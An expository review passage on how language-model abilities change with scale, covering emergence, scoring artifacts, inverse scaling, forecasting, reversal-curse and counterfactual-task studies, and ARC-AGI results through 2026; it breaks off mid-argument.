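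"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" takes its main examples from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. One test covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on it, though their training compute varied by a factor of about 50. The next version, with 13 billion parameters, scored well above zero after training with 2.3 × 10^22 operations, only twice as many as the largest of the small versions. LaMDA's scores rose in the same way at about 10^23 operations. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

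Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is especially relevant to the method claim. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when shown one worked example. OpenAI suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and proposed a network that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance without a new design, using the ordinary one-directional one and about eight times GPT-3's compute. However, nostalgebraist counts this task among those for which OpenAI had used a very poor prompt. GPT-3 may therefore have had more of the ability than its score showed, which weakens the example as evidence for scaling.

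The scale at which an ability appears also varies between model families. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models had not, although it was smaller than both and used less compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and changes to the architecture may explain this.

### Smooth and sudden improvement on BIG-bench

Most of the evidence about sudden jumps in performance comes from BIG-bench, a benchmark of 204 tasks that 450 researchers compiled. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, performance on most of the tasks improved smoothly as models grew, but on others it stayed near zero and then jumped.

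Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand, and their lists give a less tidy picture:

| How scores changed with scale | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Improved smoothly | 58 | General knowledge, simple arithmetic, unit conversion |
| Stayed at chance, then improved | 67 | Unscrambling words, logical deduction, understanding fables |
| No model beat chance | 45 | Sudoku, checkmate in one move, mathematical induction |
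| Other | 40 | Scores unrelated to scale, too few questions, or worse scores in larger models |

By this count, sudden improvements slightly outnumber smooth ones. The sorting is partly subjective, since it depends on what counts as close to chance. Wei lists a periodic table task as a smooth improvement, but other researchers have used it as an example of an emergent ability.

There was no clear pattern in which tasks improved suddenly. The share that did was highest among tasks that contributors had labelled as analogical reasoning, word meanings, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. It was fairly low for arithmetic and mathematics, where researchers had first noticed sudden improvements. Tasks labelled as logical reasoning did not stand out. Knowing a task's type would therefore not have helped much in predicting which abilities would appear suddenly. This supports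 the complaint that believers in scaling cannot say in advance what the next model will be able to do.

Every model failed on 45 of the tasks, which Wei and colleagues considered prime candidates for future emergence. These included writing Python programs, which later models learned to do well, though partly through reinforcement learning.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. The arithmetic is the same as in LeCun's argument about compounding errors. If a model gets each of L digits right with probability p, independently of the others, and only a completely correct answer counts, then

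accuracy = p^L

For a ten-digit answer, a steady rise in p has these effects:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.028 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.107 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.349 |

The number of wrong digits falls by one at each step. Whole-answer accuracy hardly changes at first and then rises to about 35 per cent. On a 100-question test, the first two models would most likely score zero or close to it, and anyone looking at the results would conclude that neither could do the task.

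Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four versions of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only perfect answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they instead counted how many tokens had to be changed to correct the same answers, the improvement was smooth. They also wrote more test questions to measure very low accuracies, and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. GPT-3's ability to add thus seems to have developed gradually.

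They then looked at the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-bench. More than 92 per cent of these appeared under two scoring methods. One gives a point only if the answer matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. This fits their explanation, but the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks researchers scored in these two ways. They also note that BIG-bench offers so many combinations of task, scoring method and model family that some apparent jumps could be due to chance.

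Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose. They trained small image networks whose average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, then counted only the images that a network had reproduced to within a fixed error. By this measure, the ability to reproduce images seemed to emerge suddenly. They claim that some of the emergent abilities reported in language models are products of the analysis, but not that language models never have emergent abilities.

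This result weakens arguments on both sides of the scaling debate. Supporters can't cite a jump from zero as evidence that something qualitatively new happened inside the network, and sceptics can't cite a score of zero as evidence that a model is making no progress, because an all-or-nothing score can hide years of improvement.

### What the scoring argument leaves open

Users often need the whole answer to be right, so a model becomes useful quite suddenly even if its underlying ability improves smoothly. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, a program with one wrong line may not run, and one bad step in a long argument can spoil the result. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of her jump rises gradually with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once she can jump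 about a metre.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of Schaeffer's argument. On three tasks where models write out an answer, they still found jumps when they used scores that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words or phrases an answer shares with a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU and one version of ROUGE are also very sensitive, and in their simulations both fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only slightly. The partial-credit results therefore do not establish whether the jumps come from the models or from the scoring.

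Multiple-choice tests are harder to reconcile with Schaeffer's explanation. The formula p^L does not apply to them, since the answer is a single letter. Each question switches from wrong to right when the model gives the correct option the highest probability. But if this happened at different model sizes for different questions, the average over hundreds of questions should rise gradually.

Schaeffer and colleagues scored LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others). A lower score is better. With this score, the sudden jumps disappeared.

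A model can improve its Brier score without getting better at picking the right option. If it guesses at random on a four-option question and puts all its confidence in that guess, it scores 0 when right and 2 when wrong, for an average of 1.5. If it instead gives each option a probability of 25 per cent, it scores 0.75. Wei and colleagues had seen a similar effect on three multiple-choice tasks. As LaMDA grew, its probabilities became less extreme, which improved its loss while its accuracy stayed at chance. The probabilities of right and wrong options began to diverge only at a certain size, and accuracy rose at about the same size. This suggests that some of the smooth improvement before the jump came from less overconfident guessing. The evidence is limited, as one of the three tasks had only 32 questions.

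### Thresholds in loss

If scale works by reducing loss, it makes sense to compare models by loss rather than by size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models, including versions saved partway through training, on 12 sets of questions.

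Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were small models trained for longer or larger models trained for less time. This is good evidence for the link between loss and ability that the strong scaling hypothesis depends on, at least among models trained on the same text.

Scores on eight of the twelve test sets improved from the start as loss fell. These covered factual questions, reading comprehension, common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and in Chinese), every model performed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. Du and colleagues think the difference is due to difficulty rather than question format, since one of the reading tests that improved from the start uses almost the same format as MMLU.

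They checked whether scoring had caused the thresholds by measuring the probability the models gave to the correct option on MMLU and C-Eval. This measure has no all-or-nothing step, but it also stayed at chance until the models reached the same loss, and then rose. The Brier score improved earlier, but they did not count this as a real gain in ability, for the reason above. They did not report such a check for GSM8K, where only the final answer counts, so all-or-nothing scoring may still explain that threshold.

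The threshold of 2.2 applies only to Du's text and tokens, and another developer's models would have a different one. But someone who had trained only models with a loss above 2.2 would have seen no progress on these exams and could easily have concluded that scaling did not help. The quantization theory may explain this, if an exam question requires several separate skills and a model fails until it has all of them.

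### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Some scores fell as models grew. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The organisers tested the 99 submissions on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, trained with between 10^18 and 10^23 operations. Some of the models were private so that contestants could not tailor their tasks to them. Eleven submissions won third prizes, and none was good enough for a first or second. Most of the winning tasks are easy for people. Contractors who answered a sample of the questions agreed with the official answers at least 98 per cent of the time.

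McKenzie's team suggests four causes:

| Suspected cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The model prefers memorised text to the instructions | Repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake |
| The model copies bad habits from its training text | Conclude that P is false, given "if P then Q" and "Q is false" |
| An easier task distracts from the real one | Answer a question to which someone has added "not" |
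| The worked examples are correct but misleading | Decide whether a bet was a good idea |

The bet task is Hindsight Neglect, on which GPT-4 reversed the downward trend. Suppose a man takes a bet with a 90 per cent chance of losing $100 and a 10 per cent chance of winning $50, and he happens to win. The bet loses $85 on average, so he should not have taken it. In the worked examples before the question, good bets always win and bad bets always lose, so a model could answer every example correctly by looking only at the outcome. In the final question the outcome is misleading, and larger models got it wrong more often. They may have failed partly because they were better at picking up patterns from the examples, including this unintended one.

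*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that these trends reversed on six of the eleven tasks, where scores fell at first but rose again in large enough models. The models were from the PaLM family, the largest of which was trained with about 4.5 times as much compute as Chinchilla. With one worked example in the prompt, scores on all the tasks that had been getting worse either leveled off or recovered at larger sizes.

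Despite these reversals, scale does not fix everything. GPT-4 still corrected a spelling mistake that it should have repeated. In another winning task, the prompt contains an instruction to ignore any later instructions, followed by a new instruction. Performance on this task improved with model size at first, then got worse. McKenzie and colleagues point out that we may not even be able to predict from small models whether larger ones will do better or worse.

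The contest also provides little evidence about how common such failures are, because contestants were looking for them. It does show that lower loss can make a model worse at something people find easy. This counts against a version of the ability claim in which every ability improves with every increase in scale. It is weaker evidence against the claim that general ability keeps growing, because many of the failures went away in larger models.

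### Forecasting scores from smaller models

Developers would like to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) lists several approaches. Some researchers, including Owen in 2024, fit benchmark scores directly to training compute. Others first predict the loss and then convert it into a score. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual conversion:

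score ≈ a × σ(b × (L − l₀)) + c

L is the model's loss on the benchmark's own questions. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, c is the score from guessing, and a is the highest possible score minus c. l₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the curve, and b sets the curve's steepness. b is negative because scores rise as loss falls.

Forecasts from the formula can fail even though it is smooth. On a four-option test with a = 0.75, b = −5, c = 0.25 and l₀ = 1.5, models with losses of 3.0 and 2.5 would score 25.0 and 25.5 per cent, a difference too small to detect on a few hundred questions. A model with a loss of 1.5 would score 62.5 per cent. Results from only the two weaker models would give almost no information about where the curve bends. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that forecasts of this kind usually assume that average loss alone determines the score, and that every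 task follows the same S shape.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues to check how often a simple relation between loss and scores holds. Only 18 tasks (39 per cent) had scores that followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, had no trend or jumped suddenly.

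Models may still have improved on some of the 61 per cent of tasks counted as irregular, since a large but sudden improvement doesn't follow the line. Lourie and colleagues measured how well the law fitted existing results, not the error in its forecasts. Their figure comes from one study, and they think better methods might improve it.

They found that small changes to an experiment could change the trend. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell irregularly in Gadre's study but followed a clean law in another, which used different models and a different number of answer options. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On one conversation task, a training collection called RedPajama looked better than another called C4 when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. A law that one laboratory finds may therefore not apply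 to another's models.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) is more optimistic. It reports that on several popular benchmarks, the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute, as long as the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same. Schaeffer's formula suggests why this might work. If loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, and an answer has L tokens, then

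−log(accuracy) ≈ L × (k/N)^α

where k and α are positive constants. Accuracy may seem to jump, but its logarithm follows a power law with the same exponent as the loss. OpenAI used a formula of the same type, with compute instead of parameters, to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval. The derivation assumes that errors in different tokens are independent, so it is at best an approximation.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which loss corresponded closely to ability when the training data stayed the same, even if the architecture or tokenizer changed. Models trained on different data can have nearly the same loss and quite different abilities. But differences in training data cannot explain all of it, since Lourie's team found irregular trends even when both the training data and the text used to measure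 loss were the same.

Two other studies try to get around the problem. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) observes that small models that fail a test completely may pass it with some help. It gives models hints of varying strength, measures how accuracy depends on both the hints and scale, and uses the results to forecast how well a larger model will do without hints. The paper reports accurate forecasts on GSM8K from models that scored near zero without help. If the method works on other tasks, some abilities that now count as emergent will become predictable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) instead forecasts the best score possible with a given amount of pretraining compute. One reason to forecast the best score rather than the average is that post-training can greatly change a model's scores without any change in pretraining compute, so the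 average trend mixes the effects of both.

### Averages and individual abilities

A model's average score across many tasks can be predictable even when its results on individual tasks are not. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, each model either always passes or always fails a given task. If the points at which models begin to pass are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a 10,000-fold range of compute, the average score rises by 25 percentage points with each tenfold increase. A researcher could easily forecast the average score of a model with ten times more compute, but could not tell from that trend which 25 additional tasks the model would pass.

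Similarly, in OpenAI's forecast for HumanEval, performance on an individual problem sometimes got worse with scale even though the average followed the formula. But averaging does not always help, because the average over all of MMLU's subjects stayed at chance in the smaller models. The subjects may depend on a common ability, in which case their scores would all start to rise at about the same point.

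Forecasts are therefore most reliable for averages over many questions, when the models are trained on the same kind of data and the smaller ones already score above chance. They are much less reliable for an ability that no existing model has shown. Windows on Theory argues that even an exact prediction of a model's loss may not reveal which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

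## Controlled tests of generalisation

A model can raise its score on a task by learning a general method or by memorising more examples, and ordinary tests often don't distinguish between the two. In 2023 and 2024, several research teams therefore changed familiar tasks so that a general method would still work but memorised examples would not. GPT-4 and its contemporaries did much worse on the changed versions. Sceptics took these results as their best evidence that the models' abilities were narrower than their exam scores suggested.

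### The reversal curse

Anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often cannot make this step. They invented facts about people who do not exist, for example that Uriah Hawthorne composed a work called *Abyssal Melodies*, so that no model could have seen them before. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on each fact in one order only, in 30 different wordings, and asked about it in both orders. The largest version of GPT-3 gave these results:

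| Order in training | Correct when the question follows that order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

All-or-nothing scoring, which can hide gradual progress, does not explain these zeros. Berglund and colleagues also found that, given the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same set. The result was the same in four versions of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, so a 500-fold increase in size made no detectable difference. Extra wordings, more facts and examples of other facts in both orders did not help either.

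The team also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parents it had named, it could name the famous child only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him as her son. This is weaker evidence than the results on invented facts, because outsiders do not know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid identifying private individuals. However, Meta's Llama base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent.

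The Skeptic in *Will scaling work?* points to a model that has read the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input and still cannot work out who Pfeiffer's son is. GPT-4 easily infers "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, so the problem is how training stores facts, not an inability to do simple logic. Berglund and colleagues suggest that when a model learns to predict B after A, the update changes what it stores about A but does not have to add A to what it stores about B.

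More text helps with well-known facts, because people write about them in both orders. But Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the problem would remain even after training on the entire internet. Writers mention a few things very often and a huge number of things rarely, so many facts will always appear in only one order.

Changing how models are trained helps them answer reversed questions much more than making them larger does. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping chosen parts such as names intact. With the same total compute, these models did far better on reversed questions than models trained in the ordinary way. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which is trained instead to fill in gaps in a text.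 After fine-tuning on facts in one order, GLM answered about 80 per cent of reversed questions correctly and Llama answered none. A new fine-tuning method then raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

Asking a 2026 model about Pfeiffer's son would be a poor retest, because the example became famous and the internet now contains the fact in both orders. A reasoning model could also get around the problem by listing actors and recalling each one's mother. A fair retest would again need invented facts, and the model would have to answer without written reasoning.

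### Multiplication and other problems with many steps

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on three kinds of problem that require many simple steps. These were multiplication, a logic puzzle in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, and a task in which the solver picks numbers from a list to get the highest total without picking any two that are next to each other. GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly 59 per cent of the time, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on larger problems.

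The researchers then tested whether GPT-3 simply needed more training on multiplication. They fine-tuned it on about 1.8 million problems of up to three digits by three and four digits by two. It was nearly perfect on unseen problems of the sizes it was trained on, but failed on larger ones. Training it on problems with the working fully written out gave the same result.

Dziri and colleagues also tried to produce grokking, in which a network that has already memorized its training data suddenly learns the general rule after much more training. The Believer in *Will scaling work?* expects grokking to give larger models more human-like insight. The researchers spent about $90,000 on extended training and saw no sign of grokking, though they could not rule out that even longer training would have worked.

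GPT-3 had learned some shortcuts. The last digit of 347 × 682 must be 4, because 7 × 2 is 14, and a model can learn to predict that digit without learning to multiply. GPT-3 was also more likely to answer correctly when its training data contained the same partial calculations. In one test on four-digit by two-digit problems, 82 per cent of the correct answers contained at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers solve such problems largely by matching them to pieces of calculations they have seen, "without necessarily developing systematic problem-solving skills".

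Dziri and colleagues also argue mathematically that these models will fail on larger problems. Their argument is close to LeCun's about compounding errors, except that it allows for recovery. They assume that recovery is much rarer than error, because a model that has gone wrong would return to the right answer only by luck. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step but only a 0.01 per cent chance of recovering from one, its accuracy over a long calculation falls to about 1 per cent. The assumption that recovery is rare is less plausible for reasoning models, which often check their work.

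The fine-tuning results do not show what a larger model would have done, because the team could not fine-tune GPT-4. A later experiment suggests that size was not the main obstacle. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on written-out working, then removed the steps a few at a time until the model gave only the answer. It learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99 per cent accuracy, whereas ordinary training failed beyond four-digit numbers. But the model had practised on nine-digit numbers, so the result does not answer Dziri's complaint that models fail on problems larger than those they have practised.

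### Familiar tasks under altered rules

In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine, so 27 + 62 is 100. A person who understands carrying in ordinary arithmetic can adapt to this with a little care. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used base 9 and other altered rules to test whether models had learned general procedures. It changed 11 tasks in ways meant to keep the difficulty about the same. The table shows four of these tasks, with a prompt that asks the model to think step by step.

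| Task | Altered rule | GPT-3.5, usual and altered | GPT-4, usual and altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 99.0% and 9.8% | 98.2% and 38.6% |
| Predict what a Python program outputs | Positions in a list start at 1 instead of 0 | 54.0% and 10.6% | 73.5% and 24.8% |
| Decide whether a conclusion follows | The premises contradict common sense | 65.4% and 42.0% | 98.8% and 82.7% |
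| Decide whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 60.2% and 48.9% | 87.8% and 53.6% |

On the chess task, GPT-4 scored close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so it had almost no ability to apply the new rule. It had understood the instructions, since it could always say where the swapped pieces started. In base 9, it could name the next number 90 per cent of the time, so misunderstanding the instructions explains only part of the drop in accuracy.

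The models did better when the altered rule was fairly common. GPT-4 scored 60 per cent in base 8 and 74 per cent in base 16, both of which programmers use, compared with 39 per cent in base 9 and 57 per cent in base 11. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on narrow procedures tied to the usual rules. They advised against dismissing ordinary tests, because scores on the usual and altered versions mostly rose together.

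GPT-4 added four-digit numbers correctly 83 per cent of the time in base 10 and 15 per cent in base 9. Memory of individual sums cannot fully explain the base-10 result because, as Gwern pointed out, there are too many pairs of four-digit numbers for a model to have seen them all. GPT-4 had probably learned a method of addition that worked for many numbers but depended on base 10. A method can be general in one respect and narrow in another, so "reasoning or memory" is a poor way to frame the question.

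The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matters more to the debate about scale than GPT-4's low scores. The two models look equally good at ordinary addition, but GPT-4 is right four times as often in base 9. The base-9 test therefore showed an improvement that the ordinary test did not, though OpenAI had changed more than scale between the two models.

### Common and rare answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, started from the training objective. A network trained to predict text should favour text that is common, they reasoned, even on tasks where how common the answer is should make no difference. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks and found this effect repeatedly. GPT-4's results include:

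| Task | Common case | Rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | 51% when the answer is a likely sentence | 13% when it is an unlikely one |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% when the answer is a likely sentence | 53% when it is an unlikely one |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's word game | 42% for the usual version | 23% for a rare version |

The cipher and the word lists each use the same rule in both columns and change only the answer, so a program that had learned the rule would be equally accurate in both. GPT-4 seems to have combined the rule with a guess about what the original text was likely to be. When it was given a coded sentence about something that was "not exactly planned from the beginning", it produced a fluent sentence about not being prepared for the apocalypse.

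The models were also better at counting to 100 than to many smaller but rarer numbers, such as 59. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, it did better if they mentioned that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. They used only unusual temperatures, above 500 degrees, so that the model was less likely to have memorized the answers.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 did substantially better than earlier models on many of them, but its errors followed the same pattern. Training on reasoning had reduced the effect of probability without removing it. This suggests that tendencies learned in pretraining can persist through a good deal of later training, at least in the first model of this kind.

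### Reworded school mathematics

Changes to school maths problems are a milder test, because the method of solution stays the same. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned problems from GSM8K into templates so a program could replace the names and numbers. Models often got one version of a problem right and another wrong. Their scores tended to fall when the numbers changed, and fell further as the problems got longer.

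The researchers also added remarks that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In a problem about how many kiwis someone had picked, for example, they mentioned that a few were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those. Mirzadeh's team concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

The irrelevant remarks are stronger evidence for this than the new numbers. The best models lost little when only names and numbers changed, which agrees with Scale AI's finding that leading models did about as well on newly written problems as on GSM8K. Irrelevant remarks lowered the score of every model, including an early version of o1. But a remark in a school problem usually matters, so a model trained on many such problems has some reason to use it. Subtracting the small kiwis is still a mistake, though it may come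 from a wrong assumption about what the question means rather than an inability to reason.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and distinguishes it from skill, which is how well a system does a task. Efficiency depends on what the system knew at the start, how much it practised and how different the new task is from what it practised. If one person plays chess well after 100 games and another plays equally well after a million, they have the same skill, but the first learned far more from each game.

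In a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet said that enough training data could make a model skilled at almost any fixed set of tasks, and might let it automate many jobs. But he argued that no training set can cover everything, because the world keeps changing. He therefore did not expect larger language models to become generally intelligent, however many skills they acquired.

Patel replied that people also spend years learning before they can reason well, and that creativity might consist of combining known patterns on a large enough scale. He pointed out that Google's Gemini 1.5 could translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Chollet answered that a model able to learn so efficiently should find his puzzles easy.

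Each puzzle in ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one public example, the first grid shows green lines and loops on a black background. In the second, the black squares inside closed loops are yellow, while shapes with a gap are unchanged. An answer counts only if every square is correct.

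Chollet said that people recruited online solved about 85 per cent of the puzzles, though Patel doubted that these people were typical. GPT-4-era language models did very badly. At the time of the interview, the best entry, by Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, had solved 34 per cent of the hidden puzzles. It used a language model, but one they had trained on millions of artificial ARC puzzles and that kept learning from the examples in each test puzzle. Chollet saw this as support for his view, because an ordinary language model's weights stay fixed after training.

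The later scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. It has reported results for all three versions, most recently in *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (all 2026).

| Test | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 (preview) | December 2024 | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 (preview), with 172 times the compute per puzzle | December 2024 | 87.5% |
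| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 | 31% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software | December 2025 | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, software with features designed by OpenAI | September 2026 | 99.9% |

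Four years of larger models and better training raised the score on ARC-AGI-1 by only five percentage points. The score then rose by about 70 points within months, when OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length, though it had also trained o3 on some of the public puzzles. This is the clearest case of a reasoning model succeeding where pretraining had made little progress. But a score of 5 per cent may understate what pretraining had achieved, because a nearly correct grid gets no credit.

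ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same type. At its launch, language models without reasoning training scored zero and reasoning models scored only a few per cent. By December, Gemini 3 Pro solved 31 per cent. The company Poetiq raised this to 54 per cent without enlarging the model, using software that made the model repeatedly check and revise its answers. The cost per puzzle rose from less than a dollar to about $31.

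ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the goal by trying things out. People can solve all of the games, but in March 2026 the best model scored 0.5 per cent. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that includes OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The 37-point gain came from the software, not from a larger network, which is why the ARC Prize Foundation uses the lower figure to compare models.

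These results overturn the prediction that systems built on language models would keep failing Chollet's puzzles, but they are weaker evidence against his definition of intelligence. Developers knew what kind of puzzle to expect and could practise on similar ones, so a high score could reflect extensive training rather than efficient learning. Chollet had said in 2024 that his view would depend on how a system succeeded, and that he wanted to see it adapt to something truly new to it. The fast progress on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to dismiss, because its games require exploration and its first scores were so low. Determining whether that progress reflects efficient learning would require knowing how much similar practice the models had.

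### People, prompts and model size

Supporters of scaling can reply that people fail some of these tests too. Most people cannot multiply three-digit numbers in their heads, and reciting the alphabet backwards is harder than reciting it forwards. Berglund and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people found it harder to recall things in reverse order. But they know of no human case as extreme as GPT-3's, where learning a fact in one order did not help at all with recalling it in the other. Wu and colleagues expect that people could adapt to altered rules given enough time, but did not test this. Without human results under the same conditions, it is hard to say how much of the gap is specific to language models.

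The comparison with humans also matters less because a person who fails at mental multiplication can do it with pencil and paper, following the same few rules however long the numbers are. When Dziri and colleagues had GPT-3 write out its working, it still failed on larger problems.

Prompting explains more of the gap between base 10 and other bases. With one worked example, GPT-4's score in base 8 rose from 60 to 97 per cent. In base 9, 16 examples raised it from 39 to 88 per cent. GPT-4 therefore had a large part of the ability but did not show it without examples, much as janus had argued about GPT-3. A real gap remains, because GPT-4 needed no examples in base 10 and the gains from adding examples were levelling off by the sixteenth.

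Sensitivity to prompts is itself a weakness, however, because users cannot always predict which wording will bring out an ability. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46 per cent of the time when they wrote the numbers in digits, and 17 per cent when they spelled them out in alternating capital and small letters. It also calculated more accurately after a sentence that added no new information.

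Supporters' strongest reply is that a failure at one model size is weak evidence of failure at the next. Performance on a task often stays at chance until a model's loss falls to a certain level, and most of these studies tested only one or two generations of models. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in base 9 arithmetic fits this reply, as does the Believer's remark that chimpanzees have worse failings than the reversal curse. The reversal curse does not, because it stayed the same across a 500-fold range of model sizes. A still larger model might behave differently, but the measurements give no reason to expect it.

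### Do new training methods count as scaling?

By 2026, developers or researchers had overcome or reduced many of these failures, but seldom by scale alone. Sceptics can fairly argue that scale is not enough if a model also needs reversed text to learn facts in both directions and reinforcement learning to solve puzzles. Someone also had to notice each problem and find a remedy, whereas a strong believer in 2020 could have predicted that the next larger model would stop making these mistakes.

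As with reasoning models in general, this counts more against a hypothesis limited to pretraining than against Gwern's broader version. Reversed text does not require a new architecture, and reinforcement learning is older than the transformer. Scale may also have been necessary for the fix to work. The Believer points out that reinforcement learning becomes much easier once a model occasionally gets the right answer, because there is then something to reward. If larger pretraining runs made those first successes possible, they contributed to the later gains even though pretraining alone did not solve the puzzles.

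The fixes also count against the common sceptical claim that the transformer is incapable of this kind of generalization. GPT-2 succeeded at long multiplication with the same architecture at a tiny size, so the task required neither a larger model nor a different kind of network.

It also matters how general a fix is. Training on reversed text solves one problem, and if every failure needed its own fix, that would fit the weak scaling hypothesis better, in which researchers keep adding missing pieces. Reasoning training improved results on ciphers, programming contests and visual puzzles, so it looks more like one general method that can itself be scaled up. Its gains are still uneven, since o1 had trouble with unlikely sentences.

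## The argument that a plateau would already have appeared

When a model fails at a task, supporters of scaling often say that a larger one may succeed. They reason that networks have kept improving over an enormous range of scale, so it would be strange if their limit lay just above today's models. Critics reply that a long trend can end without warning, and this one appeared to have ended several times between 2023 and 2025.

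### The Believer's argument

The best-known version comes from *Will scaling work?*, which Patel published in December 2023. His Believer asks why a fundamental limit on deep learning did not appear before models developed common sense, early reasoning and the ability to think across abstractions. He sees no reason to expect "some stubborn limit only between mediocre reasoning and advanced reasoning". His argument has three premises:

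1. If deep learning has a hard ceiling, the ceiling could lie at any level of ability.
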